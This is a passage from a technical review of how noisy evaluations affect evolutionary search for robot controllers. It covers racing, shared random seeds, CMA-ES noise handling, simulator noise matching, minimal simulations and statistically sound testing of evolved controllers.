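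The other version uses an empirical Bernstein bound, which depends on how much the scores vary. Over many trials, it suits controllers with steady scores better, but it includes an extra term of 3R × ln(3m/δ)/t. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel report that the Bernstein intervals were narrower on one of their tasks. That is hard to reconcile with their formulas, because within 50 trials the extra term alone is wider than the whole Hoeffding interval.

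The results were mixed. One task was to drive an underpowered car out of a valley, with or without noise in its position and speed readings. Both races succeeded in more than 80% of runs under all nine settings tested, with and without noise. CMA-ES with a fixed number of trials passed 80% under 18 of the 32 settings tested without noise. In the tests with noise, it used the best fixed number of trials and passed 80% under all three settings.

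The other task was to make a simulated chain of segments swim. With three segments, one race succeeded in most runs under six of nine settings and the other under five of nine, compared with 11 of 12 for fixed numbers of trials. With four segments, neither race succeeded, while fixed numbers did under 5 of 12 settings. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel suspect that the maximum of 50 trials was too high, so each generation used too many trials.

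Later work relaxed parts of the procedure. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel, in *Non-linearly increasing resampling in racing algorithms*, argue that races benefit from a more general rule than one new trial per round. Checking the intervals less often would reduce m and so narrow them. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a race that only compares pairs of trials, so it doesn't need a numerical score with known limits.

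### Giving every candidate the same conditions

Shared random seeds can make a ranking more accurate without extra trials. The experimenter gives all candidates the same starting positions and disturbances, a technique known as common random numbers. If two controllers have noise of standard deviation e and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the difference between their averages over n trials has a variance of

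2e² × (1 − ρ)/n

A correlation of 0.5 halves this variance, which would otherwise take twice as many trials.

Luo and colleagues measured the benefit by replaying 24 searches in which every candidate had answered all 300 questions. They looked at pairs of candidates whose full scores differed by at most 3 percentage points, and used 60 questions per candidate and a statistical model to estimate the full scores:

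| Choice of questions | Same questions for all | Different questions for each |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.9% in the right order | 62.6% |
| Informative | 73.2% | 67.4% |

Choosing informative questions, which some candidates get right and others get wrong, helped more than sharing did. In a robot experiment, the equivalent would be starting positions from which some controllers succeed and others fail. A score from such positions alone would not estimate average performance, which is one reason Luo and colleagues needed their model.

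Sharing test conditions across candidates works when the same conditions help or hinder all of them. If one light-seeker always searches to the left and another always searches to the right, a lamp on the left helps the first and hinders the second. Their errors are then negatively correlated, and sharing makes the comparison noisier.

Using the same seed in a simulator doesn't guarantee that every controller faces the same disturbances. If one controller hits a wall and the simulator draws an extra random number for the bounce, all its later sensor errors will differ from those of the other candidates. Separate random sequences for starting positions, sensor errors and collisions prevent this. On a physical robot, an experimenter can repeat a starting position but not the electrical noise in a sensor.

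### Champions and challengers

A search can also repeat evaluations only when the best controller might change. In *Behavior-based Neuroevolutionary Training in Reinforcement Learning*, Stork, Tichelmann and colleagues (2021) call the current best controller the champion. It gets new trials in every generation, and its score is the average of all its trials. Any new candidate whose single score beats this average becomes a challenger.

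The challenger then gets as many trials as the champion has had, or a preset minimum if that is higher, and replaces the champion only if its average score is higher. If there are several challengers, the search tests them in order of their first scores. After the champion changes, the search skips any remaining challenger whose first score is below the new champion's average.

This rule requires few extra trials, because most candidates get just one. It assumes that old and new trials ran under comparable conditions, since a champion tested mostly on a fresh battery could keep its place unfairly. The rule also misses good controllers that are unlucky in their first trial. With e = 2, a candidate that is truly 1 point better than a well-measured champion has a 31% chance of failing to become a challenger.

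The challenger's lucky first score can also inflate its average. If the two controllers are equally good, a challenger's first score is 1.6 points too high on average, because it could only have advanced with a positive error. Including that score makes an average of four trials 0.4 points too high and an average of 16 trials 0.1 points too high. Leaving the first score out would remove this bias but require one more trial.

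### Populations and averages that absorb noise

Some searches tolerate wrong rankings instead of trying to prevent them. A large population helps because a single lucky or unlucky score has less influence. Earlier proofs showed that a search with one parent and one altered copy per generation usually tolerates no more than about one faulty score every n/log n generations, where n is the number of bits in a candidate. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova, 2024) proves that making a moderate number of copies per generation provides strong robustness without increasing the total running time.

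*Runtime Analysis of the (μ + 1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (2026) found a similar effect in simulations with normally distributed noise. Strong noise slowed small populations by several orders of magnitude but affected larger ones much less. The best population size was greater than one and increased with the noise.

Averaging the selected controllers also reduces the effect of noise. Suppose a search keeps ten controllers that all have a useful change in one connection weight. Each also has independent random changes of typical size 1 in its other weights that survived selection by luck. Averaging the ten preserves the useful change but shrinks the random ones to about 1/√10, or 0.3. This works in CMA-ES because all candidates are variations on one centre, whereas averaging two unrelated neural networks would usually produce a useless one.

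*A Method for Handling Uncertainty in Evolutionary Optimization* (Hansen, Niederberger and colleagues, 2009) adds a noise check to CMA-ES. The check re-evaluates a few candidates in each generation and measures how much their ranks change. If the ranks change a lot, the method increases the number of trials or makes the mutations larger. Both increase reliability, because more trials reduce e and larger mutations increase s by making the candidates differ more.

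The method relies only on ranks, so it needs no assumption about the noise distribution. Unlike a race, it sets one number of trials for the whole generation. Hansen and colleagues also applied it to a physical combustion experiment.

### Weighting candidates by their chance of selection

Ordinary CMA-ES treats each noisy ranking as if it were correct. If it averages the best two candidates equally, each gets a weight of 0.5 and the others get zero. Suppose one candidate is certain to be among the best two, while two others have a 60% and a 40% chance of taking the remaining place in a noisy ranking. CMA-ES gives one of those two the full 0.5 and the other nothing.

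Wang and Lu's method, called probabilistic elite membership, would give them 0.3 and 0.2 instead. The ordinary weights average to the same numbers over many noisy rankings, so the method doesn't change the expected movement of the centre, but it does remove the random variation around it.

This variation hurts performance near an optimum. Suppose the loss in performance is the square of the distance from the best setting. A centre that always lands at distance 1 loses 1 point, while one that lands at 0 or 2 with equal probability loses 2 points on average, even though its average position is the same. Wang and Lu prove that in any such bowl-shaped region, the extra loss is at least proportional to the variance of the movement.

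Calculating the exact probabilities would take many trials, so their practical version estimates them. Each candidate gets one trial, and in the experiments at most one candidate per generation got an extra trial. The search stores the deviations from these repeats to estimate how much scores typically vary. It then adds randomly drawn deviations to the current scores, ranks the candidates 32 times and averages the resulting weights. With 4,000 trials and 15 candidates per generation, this allows about 250 generations, compared with 266 for single trials and 53 for five trials per candidate. The estimate can be wrong if the stored deviations come from an earlier stage of the search with a different kind of noise.

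When rankings are already reliable, softer weights only weaken selection. Wang and Lu therefore added a short test that measures how unstable the rankings are and switches back to ordinary CMA-ES if they are stable enough. They compared this combined method with several others on 30 artificial noisy functions and six practical tasks, four of which involved control. All methods had the same number of trials:

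| Compared with | Wins on artificial functions | Wins on practical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, ten trials per candidate | 1,126 of 1,350 | 287 of 300 |
| CMA-ES, five trials per candidate | 1,067 of 1,350 | 240 of 300 |
| CMA-ES with Hansen's uncertainty handling | 1,086 of 1,350 | 190 of 300 |
| CMA-ES, one trial per candidate | 726 of 1,350 | 139 of 300 |

Most of the advantage seems to come from avoiding repeats. The method won slightly more often than ordinary CMA-ES with single trials on the artificial functions, but it lost more often on the practical tasks (139 wins and 153 losses, with the rest tied). Wang and Lu also chose the switching threshold using the same artificial functions, which may have helped the method on them. The comparison does not include two or three trials per candidate, which might have been a better compromise than five or ten.

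### Archives that collect lucky entries

A quality-diversity search looks for many different good controllers. It divides possible behaviours into cells, for example by how much a walking robot uses each leg, and keeps an archive of the highest-scoring controller found in each cell. If the robot later damages a leg, it can switch to a controller that hardly uses that leg.

The winner's curse occurs in every cell. If 100 candidates with s = 1 and e = 2 have competed for each cell in single trials, each entry's score is about 4.5 points too high on average, or about 4,500 points in total across an archive of 1,000 cells. Because the archive stores these scores, lock-in also occurs in every cell, and new controllers come from parents that may have been merely lucky.

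Noise can also put a controller in the wrong cell. Suppose the cells divide a robot's final position into strips 10 cm wide, and its measured position has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A controller that always stops in the middle of its strip has a 0.13% chance of being recorded two strips to the right, so among 1,000 such controllers there is a 74% chance that at least one is misplaced this way. If that strip is hard to reach, the misplaced controller may face no competition and stay there.

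Adaptive sampling corrects this by applying something like the champion-and-challenger rule in each cell. A new controller gets one trial. If it outscores the current entry, both get more trials until the search has compared them on the same number of trials. The search averages their behaviour as well as their scores, and moves a controller to another cell if its average behaviour belongs there.

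Most candidates still get only one trial, so this requires far fewer trials than repeating every evaluation. However, cells with few challengers get few repeats, and those cells are the most likely to contain a misplaced controller. Re-evaluating the whole archive from time to time would find these errors, but it might leave some cells empty because the search has already discarded the controllers that lost to a lucky entry. Keeping a few runners-up in each cell avoids this but takes more memory and trials.

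### Whether to re-evaluate the parent

Re-evaluating a parent prevents lock-in, but Antipov and Doerr proved that it can do much more harm than good. Their proof concerns LeadingOnes, a benchmark that scores each string of n bits by the number of ones before the first zero, so 11101 scores 3. In each generation, the search makes one altered copy of its single parent and keeps the copy if it scores at least as high.

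In their simplest noise model, the evaluation flips one randomly chosen bit with probability q and scores the altered string. The string itself stays as it was. If the mutation also flips exactly one bit, a search with stored scores finds the best string within an expected number of generations of about

(1 + q) × n²/(1 − q)²

or fewer. This is 1.4n² for q = 0.1 and 6n² for q = 0.5. According to an earlier proof by Sudholt, a search that re-evaluates the parent takes longer than any polynomial in n once the noise rate grows faster than log(n)/n².

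The reason is that errors in this benchmark mostly lower the score. In a string of 512 bits that starts with 400 ones, noise with q = 0.1 hits one of these ones in 7.8% of evaluations. If it hits the 50th, the score drops to 49. A search that has just re-evaluated its parent would then accept a copy that had lost half of its leading ones. Such losses occur in about 3% of generations, while a mutation flips the first zero, the only way to improve, in just 0.2%. A search that kept the parent's stored score of 400 would reject the damaged copy.

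A stored score can be too high only if noise flips the first zero in the string, which has a probability of 0.02%. The search can also recover easily, because a string whose true score equals the inflated one is a single mutation away.

In experiments with 512 bits and noise that flipped one bit per evaluation on average, the search with stored scores always found the best string within 100n² generations. With re-evaluation, the best string found averaged less than 10% of the maximum score. This noise was stronger than the proof allows for, so stored scores may be more robust than the theory guarantees. Re-evaluation also uses twice as many trials per generation.

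Antipov and Doerr expect similar results on other problems, because a mutation often changes a candidate more than noise changes its score. They have not proved this, and they mention a counterexample. An ant-colony algorithm, which builds routes by reinforcing earlier successes, essentially cannot find shortest paths when travel times are random unless it re-evaluates its solutions.

The LeadingOnes result in favor of stored scores may not carry over to robot controllers. Noise in LeadingOnes leaves many scores exactly right and rarely makes one too high, whereas a robot's score is nearly always slightly wrong and often as likely to be too high as too low. An inflated score in LeadingOnes is also the true score of a nearby string, but a robot can get a score higher than any controller's true average. Suppose the best possible controller averages 10 points, the noise has a standard deviation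 of 2, and a lucky parent has a stored score of 14. Even the best controller would beat that score only 2.3% of the time, and only by luck. Arnold and Beyer's analysis also supports stored scores on a continuous problem, except where the search relies on adjusting the size of its mutations.

The proof compares a single stored score with a single fresh one, but a search can keep all of the parent's scores and combine them. In the example with 400 leading ones, noise lowers a single score in 7.8% of evaluations but lowers the median of five scores 0.4% of the time. Using a median or average also reduces the effect of a lucky first score. If each generation has 20 candidates, retesting the parent once per generation adds 5% to the number of trials.

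## Choosing the noise in a simulator

Repeated trials in a simulator reduce the effect of luck, but they cannot correct for simulated noise that differs from the real robot's. In *Learning Sequential Decision Rules Using Simulation Models and Competition*, Grefenstette, Ramsey and Schultz (1990) separated the training simulator from the target environment to study the effects of differences between them. Their task was to steer a plane away from a missile, which could not be learned by trial and error in reality.

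In noise matching, the experimenter measures the real sensors' errors and reproduces them in the simulator, so that no controller comes to depend on noise the robot won't have or on readings cleaner than the robot's. The alternative is to vary the simulator more widely than the measurements suggest, so that no controller can do well by relying on a detail the programmer got wrong. Unlike matching, wide variation also covers some errors that nobody has measured, but it makes the task harder.

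### Matching the noise of real sensors

The usual way to match noise is to keep a sensor in a fixed position, record its readings, and add random errors of the same spread to the simulated readings. In the Khepera experiments by Jakobi and colleagues, controllers evolved at the measured noise level transferred best. But the usual method treats the errors of different sensors as independent, which Meeden had found to be often wrong for neighbouring light sensors. She therefore gave each group of neighbouring sensors a shared error as well as individual ones:

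simulated reading = noiseless reading + shared error + individual error

The shared error is drawn uniformly between −d and d, and each sensor's individual error between −i and i. The readings of two equally lit sensors then have a correlation of d²/(d² + i²). A shared error of up to 8% and individual errors of up to 2% give a correlation of 0.94, and swapping the two percentages gives 0.06.

Meeden compared this model with independent errors on her light-seeking task. Each of ten runs per condition evolved a controller in simulation, tested it on the real Khepera, continued the evolution there and tested the result again. The final scores on the real robot were:

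| Overall noise | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.763 | 0.795 |
| 10% | 0.757 | 0.770 |

The difference at 5% was statistically significant, but only after the additional evolution on the robot. Immediately after the transfer, it was not.

The shared errors may not fully explain the improvement. To get an overall level of 5%, Meeden combined a shared error of up to 3% with individual errors of up to 2%. The limits add up to 5%, but the standard deviation of the sum is 28% smaller than that of a single error of up to 5%. Her new model therefore had less noise as well as more correlation.

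A match also holds only for the sensors and conditions that the experimenter measured. Meeden's light sensors, for example, were noisier in dim light. Sensors of the same type can differ too, so a model of one robot may not fit another.

### What a minimal simulation contains

Jakobi argued that a simulator can be crude as long as controllers cannot exploit its errors. He called this a minimal simulation. To build one, a programmer first chooses the base set, the real interactions that the behaviour depends on, such as the response of an infrared sensor to a nearby wall. The simulator models these roughly. It also contains implementation aspects, which are necessary to run it but have no counterpart in reality.

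The programmer varies both between trials, but for different reasons:

- Implementation aspects vary so much that a controller relying on them fails in some trials. Controllers that succeed every time have to ignore them.
- The modelled base set varies a little, by about as much as the programmer thinks the model could be wrong. Controllers that succeed every time have to tolerate errors of this size.

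A controller can rely on noise that is present at the same level in every trial, as the light-seeker that needed doubled noise did. Jakobi therefore recommends changing the noise level between trials, as well as having variation within each trial. If the level had been drawn at random between zero and double the real one, the simplified version of that light-seeker would have been almost motionless in at least half of its trials.

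He counts a controller as successful if it reliably does the task on the real robot, even if it behaves differently than it did in simulation, such as by walking slightly more jerkily.

### A T-maze without a junction

Jakobi's first demonstration used a Khepera robot in a T-shaped maze. The robot passed a light on its left or right in the first corridor and had to turn towards that side at the junction, so its controller needed some form of memory.

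The simulator had about 300 lines of code and did not model the junction. The infrared sensors have a range of only about 8 cm, so in most of a T-maze their readings are like those in a straight corridor. When the simulated robot reached the end of the first corridor, the program turned it 90 degrees and put it in the middle of a second one. The robot then had a wall in front and open space on both sides, as at a real junction, but also a solid wall behind it, where the real maze has an opening. Jakobi treated this wall as an implementation aspect. In some trials it produced maximum sensor readings, in others low or random ones, so a successful controller could not depend on it.

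The program varied the width of the corridors between 13 and 23 cm, as well as the length of the first corridor, the length of its lit section and the robot's starting direction. To allow for errors in the base set, it also changed the range of the infrared sensors from trial to trial and made the robot pull slightly to one side.

Each evaluation averaged ten trials. Evolution took about four hours on a workstation and would have taken 17 months on a real robot. Jakobi then tested one evolved controller in 60 trials in a real maze, and it turned the correct way every time. Twenty of these trials took place in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in the simulator.

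### Telling a triangle from a square

The second demonstration used the gantry robot of Harvey and colleagues, which had to approach a white triangle and avoid a white square. Controllers evolved on the physical robot had been about 80% reliable in suitable lighting, but they failed completely when the researchers hung lamps that switched on and off at different frequencies.

Under these lamps, a pixel showing the black wall could have any brightness from 0 to 13, and one showing a white shape had a brightness of 14 or 15. The simulator reproduced only these ranges. How the brightness changed within a range was an implementation aspect, so at the start of each trial the program chose whether the pixels would change at random over time, change only when the robot turned, or all keep one constant value. Pixels showing the floor or ceiling could take any value from 0 to 15, which made them useless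 to a controller. The program also shifted the camera angle, moved the corners of the shapes by up to 5 cm and varied the robot's momentum.

The controller that Jakobi tested reached the triangle in 195 of 200 trials with the lamps flashing. In three of the five failures it ran out of time, and in another Jakobi blocked the light while polishing the rails. He could not explain the fifth.

The figures for each demonstration come from a single controller, so they show that these two controllers were reliable but not how often the method produces a reliable one.

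### Where the argument can fail

A controller should work on the real robot if it uses only the base set and tolerates every error within the simulated range, and if reality lies within that range. Making sure that these conditions hold is difficult.

The programmer has to find every implementation aspect, which Jakobi considers the hardest part. Any that the programmer misses will stay the same in every trial, so controllers can evolve to rely on it. For example, a simulator that always carries out motor commands after exactly 100 milliseconds might produce controllers that depend on that delay.

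A few trials also cannot cover every combination of settings. A controller that fails in one setting out of twenty has a 60% chance of passing ten trials. Its descendants face new settings in each generation, so the weakness is less likely to persist, but a rare failure lowers the average score only slightly.

The search may also fail to find a controller that copes with all the variation, as happened with the gantry robot. Jakobi began with the type of neural network that Harvey and colleagues had used, but repeated runs failed, so he switched to another type. The new network, as well as the simulator, may therefore have contributed to his controller's advantage over the earlier ones.

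Neither demonstration included a comparison with a simulator that stayed the same from trial to trial, so they do not prove that the variation caused the transfer. Seth, who followed Jakobi's method, came closer to such a test by comparing high and low noise, and found that only the high-noise controllers transferred.

A third robot worked without any added variation. In *Running Across the Reality Gap*, Jakobi evolved controllers for a robot with eight legs and sixteen motors. His simulator calculated the speed of each side of the robot by adding up the movements of its legs, and a leg counted for less the higher it was in the air. This is physically wrong, since a raised leg doesn't push the robot. But controllers scored best by pressing down the legs that moved in the useful direction and lifting the others, which is also how the real robot walks. The score penalized losing balance and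 dragging the belly on the ground, so the simulator did not need to model falls or collisions between legs.

Jakobi says that the controllers worked on the real robot, but the legs had no sensors to record their movements, and he gives no success rate. Because of a programming error, an early version applied the penalty for losing balance at random, and it too produced controllers that walked well. Variation between trials is therefore one way to keep controllers from relying on a simulator's faults, and a score that rewards only behaviour the simulator represents well can be another.

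### Noise in the readings or in the motion

If a wheeled robot such as a Khepera turns a little too far, it can turn back, but after a similarly small error a rocket or an inverted pendulum may already be falling. In *Transfer of Neuroevolved Controllers in Unstable Domains*, Gomez and Miikkulainen studied transfer on an unstable task. A controller had to balance two poles, 1 m and 10 cm long, on a cart by pushing the cart every 0.02 seconds. It succeeded if both poles stayed up for 100,000 steps, or about 33 minutes.

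There was no physical cart. The standard equations for the problem played the part of reality, and the simulator was a neural network trained to imitate them from 500 examples. Gomez and Miikkulainen saved this network at five stages of its training, which gave them five simulators of different accuracy. They then added noise in one of two places:

sensor noise: next state = simulator(state, controller(state + noise))

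trajectory noise: next state = simulator(state, controller(state)) + noise

Sensor noise affects what the controller perceives, while trajectory noise moves the cart and the poles themselves.

| Noise in the simulator | Levels | Runs | Result under the true equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | All failed within 50 steps |
| Sensor noise | 5%, 7% and 10% | 300 | Balanced for longer, but only two succeeded |
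| Trajectory noise | 0.5% to 1.2% | 800 | Up to 91% succeeded |

The 91% success rate came from the most accurate simulator with the most trajectory noise. Twenty runs per combination can only give a multiple of 5%, so the 91% probably includes some of the extra controllers evolved for later tests.

Sensor noise produced more cautious controllers, which quickly damped the swings of the poles. This damping worked in the simulator, but under the true equations the same pushes made the poles unstable. Trajectory noise resembles the simulator's actual error, since the poles end up slightly away from where it predicts. A controller that has survived 100,000 slightly wrong movements has repeatedly corrected such errors.

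Among the controllers that transferred, those evolved with more trajectory noise generally coped with more starting positions, stronger pushes and larger changes in the length of the short pole. Those evolved with more than 1.1% noise withstood, on average, sudden pushes of more than 5 newtons, over half the force that the controller could apply.

This success does not fit Jakobi's rule that variation within a trial is not enough. The level of trajectory noise was the same throughout each run, and the final test had no noise, yet most controllers from the best condition worked.

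### When too much noise is safer than too little

Meeden repeats the common advice that too much noise is better than too little when an exact match is impossible, because a learning algorithm may exploit regularities that exist only in the clean simulator. The results with the poles support this advice, but the light-seeker that needed doubled noise contradicts it. Meeden's own final scores are weak evidence against it, since 5% noise did slightly better than 10% with both models.

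Random knocks make balancing poles harder, so a controller that copes with large knocks will usually cope with small ones or none. But in the light-seeker's case, the noise helped by pushing the robot forward. Excess noise is therefore fairly safe if it can only disturb the behaviour, but risky if it can trigger something useful, such as a movement that gets a robot out of a corner. An experimenter may not be able to tell in advance which will happen. Varying the noise level between trials, with the real level inside the range, protects against both problems better than choosing one high level.

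Excess sensor noise in a simulator does harm even when no controller exploits it, because controllers evolve to give good sensors too little weight. Suppose two sensors measure the same distance with independent errors of equal size. The best estimate is their plain average. If the simulator doubles the standard deviation of one sensor's error, the best controller in simulation gives that sensor a weight of 0.2 and the other 0.8. On the real robot, this weighted average has a 17% larger error than the plain average.

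### How much variation a search can tolerate

A simulator with a lot of variation produces noisy scores, which can prevent the search from making progress. Carvalho and Nolfi (2022), in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, measured how close a search can get to the point where this happens. They evolved controllers for five simulated robots, from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid, and varied the robots' starting posture and the effect of their motor commands. They did not vary the sensor readings or test a physical robot.

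They evaluated every population twice and compared the two rankings. Their measure is the average change in rank divided by the largest possible change. It is 0 if the rankings are identical and about 1/3 if they are random, because two random points on a line of length 1 are 1/3 apart on average. They then expressed the useful signal as

(1/3 − measured change) / (1/3)

With the larger variation in starting posture, this signal was 25% for the hopper. A controller in its population of 40 therefore moved about ten places in the ranking between two evaluations, compared with 13 if the rankings were random. The hopper and three of the other robots still learned to move well. Only the humanoid, whose signal was 3%, failed, but it learned to walk in most runs when Carvalho and Nolfi reduced the variation in its starting posture from 0.1 to 0.03 radians.

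The searches tolerated variation in the motor commands much better than variation in the starting posture. Carvalho and Nolfi suggest that the effects of motor noise build up gradually and the robot can correct them, whereas a bad starting posture takes full effect immediately. Increasing the motor noise during a trial or over the generations, so that controllers would face easy conditions first, worked no better than keeping it constant.

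With one scoring formula, substantial motor noise even led to controllers that did better when there was hardly any noise. The formula rewarded staying upright, so many searches ended with a robot that stood still. Noise made this outcome less likely. Seth also found that his high-noise searches reached good scores sooner than his low-noise ones.

### Domain randomisation and its costs

In reinforcement learning, training a policy in many randomly altered versions of a simulator is called domain randomisation. At the start of a trial, the program might draw new values for friction and for the robot's weight, motor strength, camera delay and sensor noise. This is the same idea as Jakobi's variation between trials, although the simulator may be far more detailed than his.

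Domain randomisation can also be combined with noise matching. Measurements on several robots, in several kinds of light, show how a typical sensor behaves and how much sensors differ. The designer can then centre each random range on the typical value and set its width from the measured differences. Such a range is more likely than a single matched value to cover the real sensor's behaviour, and less likely than a range chosen without measurements to include many conditions the robot will never meet.

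Noise ranges that are too wide make a policy overcautious. Suppose a robot must stop as close to a wall as possible without touching it, and its distance sensor has a constant, unknown error of up to 1 cm in either direction. To be safe, the robot must stop when the sensor reads 1 cm, which leaves a true gap of 0 to 2 cm. If the simulator draws errors of up to 5 cm, the policy has to stop at a reading of 5 cm, and on the real robot the true gap is 4 to 6 cm.

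A policy with memory can sometimes avoid this drawback. If the robot can touch the wall gently once and compare the reading with the true distance, it can correct for its sensor's error during the rest of the trial. This works only if the error stays constant within a trial, so an experimenter should not redraw a quantity at every step if it is fixed on the real robot.

Wide ranges also require more trials per evaluation, because the score has to average over the added variation. Jakobi used ten trials for the T-maze, up from two in the earlier Khepera experiments. More trials can also reinforce the caution. When Carvalho and Nolfi increased the number of trials per controller from one to as many as ten, and lengthened the search so that the number of generations did not fall, three of the five robots improved, one stayed about the same, and the two-legged walker got worse. They suspect that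 averaging over many trials favours "mediocre but reliable" behaviour over behaviour that is better but occasionally fails.

Training with noise that perfectly matches the final environment is not always best. *Shhh! Less Noise Makes for Better AI* reports that researchers from MIT, Harvard and Yale found that some reinforcement learning agents trained with little noise did better in a noisy test than agents trained in that noisy environment. They call this the Indoor Training Effect. One possible reason is that noise can hide which actions lead to reward, which makes the basic task harder to learn. Similarly, Carvalho and Nolfi's humanoid learned to walk only after they reduced the variation in its starting posture. If a policy fails in a realistic simulator, the noise may therefore be too high for learning even though it matches the robot's.

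## Testing a winning controller before trusting its score

Whatever noise the simulator uses, the search ends with a controller that it kept for its score. To find out how much of that score is real, an experimenter can freeze the controller and change one part of the evaluation at a time:

1. Run the controller in the same evaluation with fresh random seeds. The drop from the selection score to the new average is luck.
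2. Score the same runs with an independent instrument. The difference between the two averages is measurement error.
3. Remove the sensor noise, double it, and replace it with noise recorded from real sensors, using the independent instrument each time. A change in performance means that the controller depends on the noise.
4. Run the controller under the conditions of use. Any further change comes from other differences in conditions.

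Freezing a controller means keeping the network, software and settings the same. A controller that learns during a trial has to start every trial from the same state.

The fresh runs have to come before any change in conditions. *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations* (2018) tested how a lower voltage affected controllers evolved on a physical robot. It first ran five of them ten times each at the original voltage, because each had been scored on a single noisy evaluation that might not have been representative. At the lower voltage, all five average speeds fell, by up to 38%. Comparing these speeds with the scores from the search would have mixed the effect of the voltage with any drop caused by lucky scores not repeating.

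The independent instrument can be the simulator's own record of what happened, as long as the score did not use it. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 methods for controlling robot hands, describes how a simulated finger can sink so far into an object that the object cannot fall, and the grasp then counts as a success. Measuring how deeply the two overlap reveals the error, but only if the controller was never rewarded for keeping the overlap small.

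Recorded noise uses the same kind of measurement as noise matching, but the simulator replays each sensor's recorded deviations from its average instead of drawing random errors of the same spread. It takes all the sensors' deviations from the same recorded moment to preserve the correlations between them. Recordings from a stationary robot miss the electrical noise of its motors, so it helps to record with the wheels turning in the air as well.

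### How many trials a test needs

Suppose single trials have noise of standard deviation e, and the experimenter wants to detect a true difference d from a fixed number, such as the selection score. At the usual 5% significance level, the average of n trials must differ from the fixed number by 1.96 times its standard error, e/√n. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, so d = 2.80 × e/√n, or

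n = 7.85 × (e/d)²

This is the one-sample formula in Chalmers' *Calculation of sample sizes with normal distribution as a model*. With e = 2, detecting a difference of 0.5 takes 126 trials and detecting a difference of 1 takes 32.

Comparing two averages, such as performance with and without noise, takes twice as many trials per condition as comparing one average with a fixed value, because both averages have errors. Comparing two instruments on the same runs takes far fewer. If the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of 0.6 from run to run, 12 runs are enough to detect an average difference of 0.5.

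Tests that record only success or failure need many trials. According to *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 trials per controller. Robot experiments usually use far fewer. The median was 15 physical trials per condition across the 39 methods for which Abuelsamen found a stated number. Even with 20 trials each, a difference of 20 percentage points in success rate between two controllers is not statistically significant.

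Some tests can stop early when the difference between controllers is large. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) describes one that limits the risk of wrongly declaring a new controller better, however early it stops. With an ordinary significance test, checking after every trial raises the risk of getting a significant result by luck. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends early stopping to graded scores, which give credit for partly completing a task. Abuelsamen cites a difference that took 80 trials to establish from successes and failures, but 18 from graded scores.

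### One controller through all the tests

In an invented example, a simulated robot drives along a winding corridor for one minute. Its score is the distance in metres, calculated from the turning of its wheels, and e is 2 metres. The search gives each controller four trials, and the winner averages 14.6. The experimenter then runs 126 new trials in each simulated condition and 30 on the real robot:

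| Test | Instrument | Average distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Selection score | Wheels | 14.6 |
| Fresh seeds | Wheels | 12.8 |
| The same runs | True position | 12.1 |
| No sensor noise | True position | 9.4 |
| Doubled noise | True position | 12.3 |
| Recorded noise | True position | 9.9 |
| Real robot in the real corridor | Overhead camera | 9.2 |

Luck inflated the score by 1.8 metres, and wheels that kept turning while the robot was pressed against a wall added another 0.7 metres. The error from luck needs no fix because it affected only the reported number. The wheel-based score should be removed before the next search, because it may have made the search discard better controllers that spun their wheels less.

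Removing the noise lowers the score by 2.7 metres, so the controller depends on noise. Doubling the noise changes the score by 0.2 metres, which is not a clear difference because the standard error is 0.25. Recorded noise of the same size as the simulated noise hardly helps, which suggests that the controller needs a particular kind of noise. In this example, the simulator gives each sensor its own errors, while the recorded errors of neighbouring sensors rise and fall together.

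The robot probably gets stuck when it faces a wall squarely, because its left and right readings are then equal and it does not turn. Independent errors soon make the readings unequal and start a turn, but shared errors change both by the same amount. Watching the noiseless runs would show whether this happens. If it does, the experimenter could add independent random numbers to the real robot's readings, or repeat the search with partly shared errors of varying size.

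The real robot drove 0.7 metres less than the simulated robot did with recorded noise. With only 30 real trials, the standard error of this difference is 0.4 metres, so the difference could be due to chance. The recorded noise accounts for 2.2 of the 2.9 metres lost between the evaluation and the real corridor. This split depends on the order of the tests, since the noise might matter less on a different floor.

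A controller that does best without noise and slowly gets worse as noise increases merely tolerates it. One that passes all the noise tests but fails on the real robot probably depends on something else, such as the motors or a delay. Failure in simulation does not prove that a controller is useless. Abuelsamen cites one that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials but 47 of 50 trials of the same task on a real arm.

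A test in one real corridor also covers only that corridor. *Environmental Adaptation of Robot Morphology and Control through Real-world Evolution* (2020) tested twelve evolved robots 20 times each on four surfaces, three of them new to the robot. Performance changed least on the surfaces most like the one where the robot had evolved. If a controller will be used in varied places, the final test should therefore include those least like the one where it evolved.

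### Choosing among finalists

Held-out trials are no longer an unbiased test once they influence the choice of controller. Suppose five finalists are equally good and each gets 16 held-out trials with e = 2. Each average then has a standard error of 0.5, and the highest of the five is 0.58 too high on average. The experimenter can sensibly use these trials to choose a controller, but then has to reserve further trials to test the winner.

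*Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution* (2018) distinguishes "fitness", the average over the evaluation trials, from "performance", the average over later trials in new conditions. It measures the performance of each generation's best controller to find the best one of the run. This improves the choice, but the highest performance is again the highest of many noisy numbers.

An experimenter can also reuse held-out seeds across several searches, by changing the scoring formula after a poor held-out result, running a new search and testing the winner on the same seeds. After enough rounds, the formula is tuned to those seeds. In a simulator, using new seeds takes only computing time, so there is little reason to reuse old ones.

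When fresh tests are scarce, experimenters can limit what the search learns from them. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) puts an algorithm between the analyst and the held-out data and proves that this prevents overfitting, within limits set by the amount of data. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), Sun, Zeng and colleagues go further with REUSE, a method that returns only the decision to accept or reject a candidate. It counts every possible sequence of decisions and divides the permitted risk of error among them.

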